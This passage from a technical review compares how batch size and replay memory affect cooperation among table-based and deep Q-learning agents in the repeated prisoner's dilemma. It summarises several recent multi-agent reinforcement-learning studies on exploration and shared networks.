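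Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, also let reputation set the exploration rate, for learners on a grid. Cooperation increased when learners with worse reputations than their neighbours explored more and those with better reputations explored less. Cooperation was most vulnerable at intermediate baseline exploration rates, whereas batch learners in the two-player game did well at intermediate rates and badly at high ones. The learners on the grid see only their own last action and can't respond to what their neighbours just did, so their cooperation is not evidence for strategies such as win-stay, lose-shift.

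### Why a replay minibatch is different

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the value of each action. Changing the network's weights to improve one estimate also changes the estimates for other states. The learner usually stores past rounds in a replay memory and updates its network on a random sample of them, called a minibatch.

A table-based batch learner updates only from rounds played against the other player's current strategy, so a larger batch reflects that strategy more accurately. A replay memory, however, can contain rounds from before the other player changed its strategy.

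Suppose the other player used to cooperate after mutual cooperation 5% of the time and now does so 95% of the time. If 90% of the stored samples for that state predate the change, the other player cooperates in only 14% of all the samples for that state. A larger minibatch gives a more precise estimate of that 14%, but it doesn't move the estimate closer to 95%, because it draws from the same mostly outdated samples.

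Rare events also affect networks differently. In table-based batch learning, one chance round of mutual cooperation can end defection, because one sample moves an entry the same fraction of the way to its target as a thousand would. A network usually minimises the average error over the minibatch, so in a minibatch of 4,096 the same round would have little influence. However, the round stays in the memory, so the learner may draw it again many times. The effects of batch size in table-based learning may therefore not apply to minibatch size.

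### What do experiments with neural networks show?

Very little published work seems to vary the learning rate or batch size for independent deep learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The closest experiments either use a single combination of settings or let the players share a network.

Bertrand and colleagues tested a network with 32 hidden units in self-play, in the same game as their table-based learners. They first trained it against a random opponent to make its starting values optimistic. The exploration rate, as usually defined, then fell from 1 to 0.02 over 600 steps. The minibatch size was 16,384, the replay memory held up to a million samples, and δ was 0.8. The players reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 of the 10,000 iterations.

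This outcome matches the theorem for table-based learners, but the deep learners reached it differently. In the theorem, the players keep defecting whenever their last actions differed. The deep learners began to cooperate in that case first, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. They went back to defecting when their last actions differed only at the end. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how the deep learners arrived at this strategy.

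The experiment also shows little about how the settings affect cooperation, because Bertrand and colleagues present five runs that all use the same settings, and they leave the learning rate out of their list. Both players used the same network, so the runs don't show whether two separate networks would learn to cooperate.

*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) gives each agent its own network, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.99. Agents discard their stored rounds after every update, so they learn only from recent behaviour. This is closer to the fresh batches of table-based learners, and changing only the number of rounds between updates could test the effect of batch size.

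Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied exploration among 900 agents on a grid that all shared one network. The agents used Boltzmann exploration with a temperature that fell during training. Cooperation declined as exploration increased, especially when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. The gap between the two actions' estimated values also shrank towards zero. Exploration similarly narrows the gap that protects win-stay, lose-shift in table-based learning, so this part of the earlier explanation may also apply to networks.

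The decline persisted when Weng and Lee changed the learning rate and the size of the replay memory. Their memory held 90,000 samples but covered only the last 100 steps, because 900 agents each added one sample per step. For a single learner in a two-player game, a memory of the same size would cover the last 90,000 rounds, so its samples could be much more outdated.

Weng and Lee attribute the decline to sharing a network, because the decline levelled off and partly reversed when they divided the agents into ten groups with separate networks. But the separate groups cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to set the threshold for sustained cooperation at 15% for the groups, compared with 55% for the fully shared network. Sharing may therefore make cooperation both more common and more sensitive to exploration, in which case agents with fully independent networks could cooperate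 even less.
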